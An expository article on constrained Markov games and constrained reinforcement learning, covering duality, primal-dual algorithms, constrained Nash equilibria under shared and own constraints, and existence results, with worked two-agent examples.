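# Constrained Markov games: equilibria and learning among agents with safety constraints

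## One agent with constraints, and games without them

A constrained Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, or agents, that act over time in a shared environment. Each agent collects its own reward and must keep the expected amount of some cost (collisions, delay, energy) under a fixed bound. Each agent's actions affect the others' rewards and costs, and the situation everyone faces next. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of road traffic, where each car's goal is to reach its destination quickly, and whether a move at a junction causes a crash depends on what the other cars do.

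The model draws on both game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. According to Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021), Altman and Shwartz were the first to study constrained Markov games with finitely many states and actions. Early applications were in telecommunications, where, for example, an audio service on a shared network must minimize data loss while keeping its delay below a limit.

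A constrained Markov game combines two simpler models. One has constraints but a single agent, and the other has several agents but no constraints.

### One agent and a bound

The one-agent model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the agent sees a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and incurs costs $c_1(s,a), \dots, c_m(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the value of a policy is

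$$V_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average per step, so a constant reward of 1 has value 1. The same formula with $c_j$ in place of $r$ gives the expected cost $V_{c_j}(\pi)$. The agent's problem is to maximise $V_r(\pi)$ subject to $V_{c_j}(\pi) \le b_j$ for every $j$. (Much of the literature flips the sign and asks that a "utility" stay above a threshold, or uses episodes of $H$ steps instead of discounting. Neither changes the ideas.)

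A policy is feasible if it meets its bounds. The bounds apply to expected values, so a robot that meets a bound on expected collisions may still collide on a particular run.

An agent without constraints always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and it can compute that policy by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that both facts can fail when there are constraints. For example, suppose there is one state and two actions, the first with reward 1 and cost 1 and the second with reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost can be at most 0.3. Always choosing the first action breaks the bound, and always choosing the second earns nothing. The best policy chooses the first with probability 0.3, which gives an expected reward of 0.3 and uses up the bound exactly.

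### Counting visits instead of choosing probabilities

With many states the problem looks hard, because the value is not a concave function of the policy. For example, a warehouse robot might enter an aisle with probability $x$ and, once inside, pick up a parcel with probability $y$, so that its reward is proportional to $xy$. The policy $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is halfway between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but it earns only a quarter of the full reward, while the average of the rewards for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is half.

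The way out is to change variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which each state-action pair occurs:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Reward and cost are now plain weighted sums, $V_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\rho(s,a)$ and likewise for each $c_j$. Write $\nu(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$. The CMDP becomes a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

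$$\max_{\rho \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\rho(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} c_j(s,a)\rho(s,a)\le b_j \ \text{ for every } j,$$

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\nu(s) + \gamma \sum_{z,a} p(s\mid z,a)\rho(z,a) \ \text{ for every } s.$$

The second line is bookkeeping: the time spent in a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Every $\rho$ that balances the books is the occupancy measure of some policy, and the agent gets that policy back by division,

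$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

In a state with zero occupancy the division is undefined, and any choice of action will do, since the agent never gets there.

For the warehouse robot, averaging the two occupancy measures produces a robot that enters the aisle half the time. Division then gives $x=\tfrac12$ but $y=1$, because all the time in the aisle came from the policy that picks up the parcel. This robot earns the missing half. The set of occupancy measures is convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member), and nearly all the convenient properties of the one-agent problem follow from this convexity.

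### Prices instead of bounds

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, which rules it out for most large problems. The popular alternative puts a price on cost. With one constraint, to keep the notation light, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$ the agent faces an ordinary problem without constraints and with reward $r-\lambda c$. The dual function $d(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the best value at that price. It is never below $P^*$, the best value of the constrained problem, since every feasible policy has $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge V_r(\pi)$. The dual problem looks for the price that makes $d(\lambda)$ smallest, and whatever distance remains between this minimum and $P^*$ is the duality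 gap.

With one agent there is no gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved this for bounded rewards under the Slater condition, which requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to meet the constraint with room to spare, $V_c(\bar\pi)\le b-\xi$ with $\xi>0$. The argument is short enough to give. Let $P(b)$ be the best value attainable under bound $b$. Take optimal occupancy measures for two different bounds and average them. The result belongs to some policy, costs at most the average of the two bounds and earns the average of the two rewards. So $P$ is concave, and by the Slater condition it has a tangent at $b$ with a finite slope $\lambda^*$. Every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

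$$V_r(\pi)\ \le\ P\big(V_c(\pi)\big)\ \le\ P(b)+\lambda^*\big(V_c(\pi)-b\big),$$

and moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*)\le P(b)$. Hence $d(\lambda^*)=P^*$, a property known as strong duality.

The proof also shows that the multiplier is the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of relaxed bound. The Slater condition limits the size of the multiplier, because $P^* = d(\lambda^*) \ge V_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi$ and so $\lambda^*\le (P^*-V_r(\bar\pi))/\xi$. In the two-action example, $\bar\pi$ can be "always do nothing", with $\xi=0.3$, and the limit is $0.3/0.3=1$, which here equals the true multiplier.

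Strong duality depends on the agent facing one definite environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The duality gap in this example is positive and falls to zero when the interval shrinks to a point.

Even when the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier $\lambda$ need not produce the optimal policy. In the two-action example, choosing the first action with probability $q$ gives a penalized reward of $q(1-\lambda)$. The agent always takes the first action if $\lambda<1$ and never takes it if $\lambda>1$. If $\lambda=1$, every $q$ is equally good, including the infeasible ones, so no fixed penalty singles out the optimal $q=0.3$. Designers who hand-tune a penalty weight are therefore not solving the constrained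 problem, which is why the usual algorithms keep adjusting $\lambda$.

Those algorithms are primal-dual loops. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which for costs reads

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q_k(s,a)\big),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(V_c(\pi_k)-b)\big]_+ .$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the value, under the reward $r-\lambda_k c$, of taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi_k$ afterwards. The step size is $\eta$, and $[x]_+$ means the larger of $x$ and 0. The first update shifts probability towards actions that do well under the current $\lambda_k$. The second raises $\lambda_k$ when the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

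### What a guarantee is a guarantee of

In a simplified version of the two-action example, the agent responds fully to each price and does nothing when it is indifferent. With a starting price of $\lambda=0$ and a step size of 0.1, the price rises by 0.07 a round for fourteen rounds, to 0.98. It then repeats a ten-round cycle forever, staying between 0.97 and 1.06. In each cycle, the agent takes the first action with certainty in three rounds and does nothing in the other seven. On average it takes the first action 30% of the time, which is the optimal rate, but it never plays the optimal policy, or anything near it, in any single round.

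Whether this counts as success depends on how regret and constraint violation are measured. Regret is the total reward lost over $K$ rounds compared with an optimal feasible policy $\pi^*$, and constraint violation is the total excess cost. Efroni and colleagues define each in two ways. The weak version sums signed errors, $\sum_k (V_c(\pi_k)-b)$ for violation, so rounds under the bound offset rounds over it. The strong version sums only the positive parts, $\sum_k [V_c(\pi_k)-b]_+$. Over one cycle of the example, the weak violation is zero and the strong violation is 2.1 (three rounds, each 0.7 over the bound). Weak and strong regret are also zero and 2.1. As the cycle repeats, the strong totals grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the weak totals stay bounded.

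Only the strong version is reassuring for a vehicle learning on a real road. Efroni and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ on it for methods that solve a linear program in every episode. For methods with multipliers, they could bound only the weak version and left the strong version open. Müller and colleagues resolved this in 2024 with the first primal-dual method whose strong regret and strong violation both grow more slowly than $K$.

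Convergence theorems also differ in which policy they cover. An average-iterate guarantee covers the mixture obtained by drawing one of the $K$ policies at random and then following it. A best-iterate guarantee ensures that at least one of the $K$ policies is good, but may not identify which one. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy, which is the one an engineer would deploy. In the example, the average iterate is optimal, but no individual iterate is good.

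Small strong regret and violation imply a good best iterate, because positive errors that are small on average must be small at least once. They do not imply a good last iterate, as Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. A last-iterate guarantee, in turn, does not limit the damage done during training.

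If the model is small and known, an engineer can turn the mixture into a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures and dividing by each state's total. With a neural network or another compact policy, the engineer would have to store every past version, because the mixture's guarantee does not apply to a policy made by averaging their parameters. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture meets its bound only on average over the random draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly.

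The main way to stop the oscillation is regularisation. Müller and colleagues, building on work by Ding and colleagues, add to the Lagrangian a small multiple $\tau$ of the policy's entropy (a measure of how random it is) and a term $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2$. The agent's response then varies smoothly with the multiplier $\lambda$, and the policy and multiplier converge to a single point, which is slightly off the correct solution. In the two-action example this point satisfies $q=0.3+\tau\lambda$, so $q$ is about 0.40 for $\tau=0.1$ and 0.31 for $\tau=0.01$. A smaller $\tau$ brings the policy closer to the bound but slows convergence, and much of the theory is about balancing the two.

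These methods still need a lot of computation. When the agent knows the model, Lu and colleagues need on the order of $\epsilon^{-5}$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, for a final policy within about $\epsilon$ of optimal and of feasible. Careful initialisation reduces this to $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, and nearly solving the problem for the current Lagrange multiplier at every step reduces it to $\epsilon^{-2}$. (Their final policy is the last iterate after a further round of optimisation at the final multiplier.) When the agent has to learn the model by acting in it, Tran and colleagues count complete episodes. The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues needs $\epsilon^{-14}$. The best results of 2026, one by Tran and colleagues and one by Zuo and colleagues, need $\epsilon^{-6}$, while the known lower bound is $\epsilon^{-2}$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, constants aside, that is a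 million episodes against a hundred. Last-iterate convergence for one agent has been proved, but nobody knows how much computation or how many episodes it has to take.

### Several agents, no constraints

A Markov game has the same states and steps, but $n$ agents act at once. Agent $i$ picks $a_i$, the joint action is $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and the rewards $r_i(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ depend on the whole joint action. A stationary policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history. Agents randomise independently unless something coordinates them, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The value $V_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s discounted reward under the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies.

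There is usually no joint policy that is best for every agent at the same time, so the theory looks for stable ones. A best response of agent $i$ to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that maximises its own value while the others stay put. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent is playing a best response:

$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

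Fink, Takahashi and Sobel showed that discounted games with finitely many states always have one in stationary policies.

Now put costs back in, with $c_i(s,a)$ for agent $i$, and look at the game from that agent's seat. If the others' policies are stationary and stay fixed, their randomness is just another part of the environment, and agent $i$ can average over it. Write $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)=\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$ for the probability that the others play $a_{-i}$. Then

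$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar c_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,c_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar p_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These three objects, with the agent's own bounds, define a CMDP. Finding a best response among constrained agents is therefore a one-agent problem, which the linear program above solves after substituting the barred quantities. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak build their existence proof on this reduction. They also note that agent $i$ gains nothing from using a history-dependent policy against stationary opponents, because some stationary policy produces the same occupancy measure.

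The feasible policies and the correct multiplier in the reduced problem depend on the other agents' policies. In the two-action example, suppose the cost of 1 arises only when a second agent also takes its first action, which it does with probability $w$. The averaged cost of the first action is then $w$, and the best response is to take it with probability $0.3/w$, or always if $w\le 0.3$. At $w=1$ this is the original problem, with answer 0.3 and multiplier 1. At $w=0.6$ the answer is 0.5 and the multiplier is $1/0.6\approx 1.67$. At $w=0.2$ the bound no longer binds and the multiplier is zero. Each of these is a CMDP without a duality gap, but strong duality can fail when all the agents' policies are chosen together, as Alatur and colleagues showed.

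## What counts as an equilibrium among constrained agents

An equilibrium of a constrained Markov game is a joint policy that solves every agent's CMDP at the same time. An exact definition must specify whose bounds apply when a single agent considers changing its policy.

The game has the states, joint actions, transition probabilities and rewards of a Markov game. In addition, every agent $i$ has some cost functions $c_i^1,\dots,c_i^{m_i}$, which may depend on the state and on everyone's actions, and a bound $b_i^j$ for each of them. A joint policy $\pi$ is $i$-feasible if $V_{c_i^j}(\pi)\le b_i^j$ for all of agent $i$'s costs, and feasible if it is $i$-feasible for every agent. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy with

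$$V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i' \text{ that makes } (\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\ i\text{-feasible}.$$

In Altman and Shwartz's definition, an equilibrium has to meet every agent's bounds, while a deviation has to meet only the bounds of the agent who deviates. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) restates the definition for two agents. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues use it for costs averaged over time instead of discounted in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*.

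An agent's own constraint binds only that agent. It may depend on that agent's behaviour alone, like a limit on the energy a transmitter uses, or on everyone's behaviour, like a limit on the delay a transmitter suffers in a crowded network. A shared constraint is a single bound on a common cost, $V_c(\pi)\le b$, that binds all agents. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) mentions countries under a common emissions threshold, electricity markets with limited transmission capacity, and vehicles that must not collide. The definition above covers shared constraints as the special case in which every agent's own constraint is the same. An agent may deviate in this case only if the joint policy stays feasible for everyone.

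Economics has long had the same idea for static games, where each agent makes one choice and there are no states. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, agent $i$ chooses from a set $X_i(x_{-i})$ that depends on the others' choices $x_{-i}$, and no agent can do better by switching to another choice in its set. Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, give the example of a climate treaty. If total emissions must stay below $e$ and the other countries emit $e_{-i}$, country $i$ can emit anything from 0 to $e-e_{-i}$. The paper traces these games to Debreu in 1952 and lists older names for them, such as "abstract economy" and "pseudo-Nash equilibrium". Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) survey the field, which has since spread well beyond economics.

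Alatur and colleagues describe their equilibrium as an extension of the generalised Nash equilibrium. A constrained Markov game becomes a generalised game when each agent's whole policy is treated as a single choice. If agents choose occupancy measures instead, the equations that agent $i$'s measure must satisfy contain transition probabilities that depend on the others' policies. Each agent's feasible set then depends on what the others choose, so even a Markov game without cost bounds is a generalised game.

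Algorithms rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, so theorems usually guarantee an approximate one. In an ε-equilibrium, the joint policy is feasible and no permitted deviation gains any agent more than ε. Here ε applies only to rewards. Some theorems give a weaker guarantee that also lets the costs exceed their bounds by up to ε.

### A game with a curve of equilibria

Alatur and colleagues give a two-agent game that is small enough to solve by hand. There is one state, each agent has two actions, and both agents receive the same reward:

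| | Agent 2 chooses action 1 | Agent 2 chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses action 1** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses action 2** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

The agents share the constraint that the expected cost is at most 1/2. Without it, both would always choose action 2 and earn 4.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose action 2. They randomise independently, so the expected reward is

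$$3(1-p)(1-q)+2p(1-q)+2(1-p)q+4pq \;=\; 3-p-q+3pq,$$

and the constraint is $pq\le\tfrac12$. For fixed $q$ the reward is a straight line in $p$ with slope $3q-1$. Agent 1's best response therefore depends on which side of 1/3 the other agent is:

- If $q<\tfrac13$, agent 1 wants $p$ as small as possible and chooses $p=0$.
- If $q=\tfrac13$, every $p$ is equally good.
- If $q>\tfrac13$, agent 1 wants $p$ as large as the constraint allows, which is $1/(2q)$, or 1 if $q\le\tfrac12$.

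The same holds for agent 2 with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. An equilibrium is a pair in which each probability is a best response to the other.

If $q<\tfrac13$, then $p=0$, and agent 2's best response is $q=0$. So $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium, with reward 3. If $q=\tfrac13$, this is a best response for agent 2 only if it is also indifferent, which requires $p=\tfrac13$. That gives the equilibrium $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, with reward $\tfrac83$.

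If $\tfrac13<q<\tfrac12$, agent 1 responds with $p=1$. Agent 2's best response to that is $q=\tfrac12$, so no equilibrium has $q$ in this range. If $q\ge\tfrac12$, agent 1 responds with $p=1/(2q)$, and agent 2's best response is the original $q$. Every point on the curve $pq=\tfrac12$ with both probabilities between 1/2 and 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

On the curve, the reward is $4.5-p-q$. It is 3 at the two ends, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, and rises to a maximum of $4.5-\sqrt2\approx3.086$ in the middle, at $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.707$.

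These differences are small, so the size of ε matters a lot. At a point $(x,x)$ between the equilibria $(0,0)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, an agent can gain at most $x(1-3x)$, by switching permanently to action 1, and this gain never exceeds $1/12\approx0.083$. With ε = 0.1, every point on the segment between them is therefore an approximate equilibrium, although only the two endpoints are exact ones. An ε of 0.1 is also larger than the difference between the best equilibrium and the cautious one at $(0,0)$.

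### Who has to hold back

At $(1,\tfrac12)$, agent 1 always chooses action 2, and agent 2 must avoid it half the time to satisfy the constraint. At $(\tfrac12,1)$, the roles are reversed. Both points are equilibria, as is every point on the curve between them. Neither agent can move along the curve alone. At $(1,\tfrac12)$, for example, agent 2 may not raise $q$ while $p=1$, and agent 1 would only lose reward by lowering $p$.

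When the reward is common, the agents agree that the middle of the curve is best, but a small private interest is enough to end this agreement. Suppose each agent also receives 0.5 whenever it chooses action 2. The curve still consists of equilibria, but agent 1 now earns 3.5 at $(1,\tfrac12)$, about 3.44 in the middle and 3.25 at $(\tfrac12,1)$. Agent 2's earnings are reversed, so each agent prefers the end where the other chooses action 2 less often. A shared constraint limits the total cost but does not determine how the agents divide the burden of meeting it.

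*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives the classic way to choose among such equilibria. At an equilibrium, each agent's constrained problem has its own multiplier, and these multipliers can differ even though the agents share the constraint. In a normalised equilibrium they are equal, as if a single authority penalised every agent at the same rate.

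In the two-agent example, agent 1's priced reward is $3-p-q+3pq-\lambda_1(pq-\tfrac12)$. Its slope in $p$ is $-1+3q-\lambda_1 q$, which is zero when

$$\lambda_1 = 3-\frac1q,\qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad \lambda_2=3-\frac1p .$$

On the curve these are equal only at $p=q$, where both are $3-\sqrt2\approx1.586$. The full list of equilibria, with three points standing for the curve, is:

| $(p,q)$ | Reward | Agent 1's multiplier | Agent 2's multiplier |
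|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ | 2.667 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,\tfrac12)$ | 3 | between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| $(0.707,0.707)$ | 3.086 | 1.586 | 1.586 |
| $(\tfrac12,1)$ | 3 | 2 | between 0 and 1 |

At the ends of the curve, one agent already chooses action 2 with certainty and would keep doing so over a range of multipliers. The agent who holds back more has the higher multiplier, because it would gain more from a looser bound. Equal multipliers give the even split, and other fixed ratios give other points. For example, if agent 2's multiplier must be 1.5 times agent 1's, the solution moves to about $(0.88,\,0.57)$, where agent 2 holds back more.

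Equal multipliers are a choice, since agents can share a constraint without sharing its multiplier. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) studies a dynamic game whose agents share constraints on the expected state, and considers only games in which they share the multipliers too. An analyst who assumed equal multipliers when inferring the agents' rewards from play at $(1,\tfrac12)$ would get the rewards wrong.

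*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that Rosen's theory also assumes the set of feasible joint strategies is convex, and that even simple bilinear constraints violate this. In the example, both $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$ are feasible, but their midpoint $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$ has an expected cost of $\tfrac9{16}$, which is over the bound. Each agent's options do form an interval when the other's policy is fixed.

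The failure has practical consequences, because much of the current literature looks for normalised equilibria by another route. It seeks a feasible point $x^*$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i}(x^*)\,(x_i-x_i^*)\ \le\ 0\quad\text{for every feasible } x,$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy. Such a point is a variational equilibrium. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, show that in convex games with a convex shared constraint the variational equilibria are exactly those that one common multiplier supports. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) also aims at variational equilibria, on the ground that the full set of generalised equilibria is hard to characterise and compute.

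The equivalence fails in the two-agent example. At the middle of the curve both slopes are about 1.12, so the inequality requires $p+q\le\sqrt2$ for every feasible pair. The midpoint fails this test because $(1,\tfrac12)$ is feasible and has $p+q=1.5$. No other point on the curve satisfies the inequality either. The only variational equilibria are $(0,0)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, so a method that solved the inequality perfectly would miss the game's best equilibrium.

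### Deviations at someone else's expense

Now suppose the rewards stay the same, but only agent 2 incurs the cost and is subject to the bound. Agent 1 might be a lorry that is never damaged in a collision, and agent 2 a cyclist. Agent 1 is now unconstrained, so it chooses action 2 with certainty whenever $q>\tfrac13$, and agent 2 has to respond with $q=\tfrac12$. The only point on the curve that is still an equilibrium is the end $(1,\tfrac12)$, where only agent 2 holds back. The other two equilibria remain.

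The middle of the curve shows why the rest disappears. If agent 1 moves from $p=0.707$ to $p=1$, the reward rises from 3.086 to 3.414 and agent 2's expected cost rises from 0.5 to 0.707. This puts agent 2 over its bound even though its own policy has not changed. A shared constraint rules out this move, but own constraints allow it because only the deviating agent's bounds must hold.

Braouezec and Kiani prove a general version of this comparison. If all agents in any static game with own constraints agree to respect everyone's constraints as well as their own, every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium. Such an equilibrium meets all the bounds, so it is feasible in the new game. No agent can gain from a deviation that respects its own bounds, and the agreement only removes some of those deviations. The agreement can also create new equilibria, even where the original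 game has none.

In the example, the agreement adds the equilibrium with the highest reward, though additional equilibria are not necessarily better. The agreement also adds equilibria that suit agent 2 better if agent 2 has any private interest in choosing action 2.

Rewards, costs and bounds are not enough to determine which version is the right model. Altman and Solan (2009), in *Constrained Games*, argue that the modeller must also specify how an agent values other agents meeting their constraints. They study three attitudes and find that these lead to completely different equilibrium behaviour. One is indifference, which corresponds to own constraints. Indifference is a natural assumption for competing telephone companies, but it would be worrying in cars.

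### Average bounds and bounds at every step

All the constraints so far bound expected total cost. If the cost of 1 stands for a collision, the agents in the middle of the curve collide in half of all plays and still meet the bound. A smaller bound would only make the collisions rarer.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) object to expected-cost bounds for this reason and require the constraint to hold in every state the agents visit. In the two-agent example, this means the agents must never both choose action 2, so at least one of $p$ and $q$ must be zero. The other agent then also does best with action 1, so $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium left. Its reward is 0.086 lower than that of the best equilibrium under the expected-cost bound.

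In a game with more than one state, a constraint that must hold at every step can be satisfied now even though a later violation is unavoidable. A car that is one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. Li and Azizan therefore work with the set of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, known as a controlled invariant set. Inside it, each agent may take only actions that keep the system inside, given what the others do, and the agents maximise their common reward. Outside it, they try to keep violations small. An equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve alone without breaking the shared safety requirement.

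The constraint thus becomes a restriction on the actions allowed in each state. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* makes a similar reduction for anytime constraints, under which the accumulated cost may never exceed a budget during a run. Li and Azizan's agents also search for the safe set one agent at a time, so the set they find is itself a kind of equilibrium. It may be smaller than one they could reach by changing their policies together.

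The two kinds of bound agree in one case, when a cost is never negative and its expected total may be at most zero. The cost must then be zero at every step with probability one. But the expected total can't be strictly below a bound of zero, so the Slater condition fails and the usual guarantees for games with expected costs no longer apply.

### What holds agents to their bounds

A constrained Nash equilibrium is feasible by definition, so the bounds hold as long as every agent follows its part. The definition does not guarantee that agents have a reason to do so, because it compares the equilibrium only with permitted deviations.

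At every point on the curve, at least one agent would gain by breaking the bound, so these equilibria are stable only if something outside the game rules out violations. In the middle of the curve, either agent can raise the reward by 0.328 by breaking the bound. At $(1,\tfrac12)$, agent 2 can raise it from 3 to 4 by always choosing action 2. The equilibrium $(0,0)$ is stable without outside enforcement, because an agent who deviates from it loses reward and no single agent's deviation can raise the expected cost above zero.

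An agent will meet some of its own constraints out of self-interest. An audio service that misses its delay limit is useless to its operator, so the operator will want to meet the limit without supervision. An agent has no such motive to respect a bound on harm to others. Braouezec and Kiani state that sharing a constraint takes a binding agreement or a regulation, and that negotiating an agreement can be costly. If one company builds all the agents, it can write the restriction into their software. This works for a fleet of warehouse robots but less well at a junction where cars from several manufacturers meet.

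A bound on an expected value is hard to supervise because a regulator sees actions, not probabilities, and no single action breaks the rule. If agent 1 switches from $p=0.707$ to $p=1$, the evidence is an unbroken run of action 2. An agent still following the agreed policy would play action 2 ten times in a row with probability $1/32$, so even ten rounds would leave some doubt.

Fines do not solve the problem either. At the normalised price of 1.586 per joint choice of action 2, both agents are willing to stay at the middle of the curve. But it is also stable for both agents to always choose action 2, which has twice the permitted cost. Each agent then receives 2.414 after the fine and would receive 2 if it switched to action 1 alone.

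Agents who each respect the shared constraint can still break it by accident. At $(0.6,0.6)$ the expected cost is 0.36, and either agent may raise its probability to 0.833 if the other stays at 0.6. If both do so in the same round, the expected cost rises to 0.694, which violates the constraint. The definition covers one deviation at a time, but learning agents usually change their policies simultaneously. Accordingly, Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, find that their otherwise decentralised algorithms need repeated coordination on the way to the equilibrium. Alatur and colleagues expect the same of agents learning under shared constraints in Markov games.

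## Why equilibria exist when every agent can always meet its constraints

A discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary Nash equilibrium if no agent has constraints. With constraints it may have none, even if there are only one state and two agents, and only one of the agents is constrained.

Suppose a delivery driver can park legally (action 1) or in a bus lane (action 2), and a traffic warden can stay away (action 1) or inspect the lane (action 2). Parking in the bus lane saves the driver time worth 1. A ticket is a cost of 1, and the driver's expected number of tickets must be at most $v$. The warden, who has no constraint, gains 1/2 by catching the driver and loses 1/2 by inspecting an empty lane.

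| | Warden stays away | Warden inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver parks legally** | driver 0, warden 0, no ticket | driver 0, warden −1/2, no ticket |
| **Driver uses bus lane** | driver 1, warden 0, no ticket | driver 1, warden 1/2, ticket |

Let $p$ be the probability that the driver uses the bus lane and $q$ the probability that the warden inspects it. The driver's expected reward is $p$ and the expected cost is $pq$, so the driver uses the lane as often as the bound $v$ allows, which means $p=v/q$ if $q>v$ and $p=1$ otherwise. The warden's expected reward is $q(p-\tfrac12)$, so the warden always inspects if $p>\tfrac12$, never inspects if $p<\tfrac12$, and is indifferent if $p=\tfrac12$.

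If $v=0$, so that the driver must never get a ticket, the game has no equilibrium. If the warden never inspects ($q=0$), the driver always uses the lane, and the warden then wants to inspect every time. If the warden inspects with any probability $q>0$, however small, the driver must stay out of the lane ($p=0$), and the warden's best response is then never to inspect.

With $v=0.1$ the game has exactly one equilibrium. If $p$ were above 1/2, the warden would always inspect, and the driver could choose at most $p=0.1$. If $p$ were below 1/2, the warden would never inspect, and the driver would choose $p=1$. That leaves $p=\tfrac12$, which is a best response for the driver only if $0.1/q=\tfrac12$, so $q=0.2$. The same reasoning gives the equilibrium $p=\tfrac12$, $q=2v$ for every $v$ between 0 and 1/2, including a bound as small as one ticket in a million.

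### The theorem

Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that a constrained Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, provided that every agent can stay strictly within its own bounds whatever the others do. In the setting, as Altman and colleagues describe it, all agents jointly control one process, see its current state and know all past actions.

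The proviso is the Slater condition for games. In the form that Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use for discounted costs, it requires that for every stationary joint policy $\pi$ and every agent $i$ there is a policy $\pi_i'$ with

$$V_{c_i^j}(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\ <\ b_i^j\quad\text{for all of agent } i\text{'s costs } j .$$

The policy $\pi_i'$ may depend on what the others are doing. Altman and colleagues assume a stronger version, in which agent $i$ has one fallback policy that keeps it below its bounds by some fixed margin whatever policies the others use. The driver satisfies this stronger version for every $v>0$, because legal parking never leads to a ticket.

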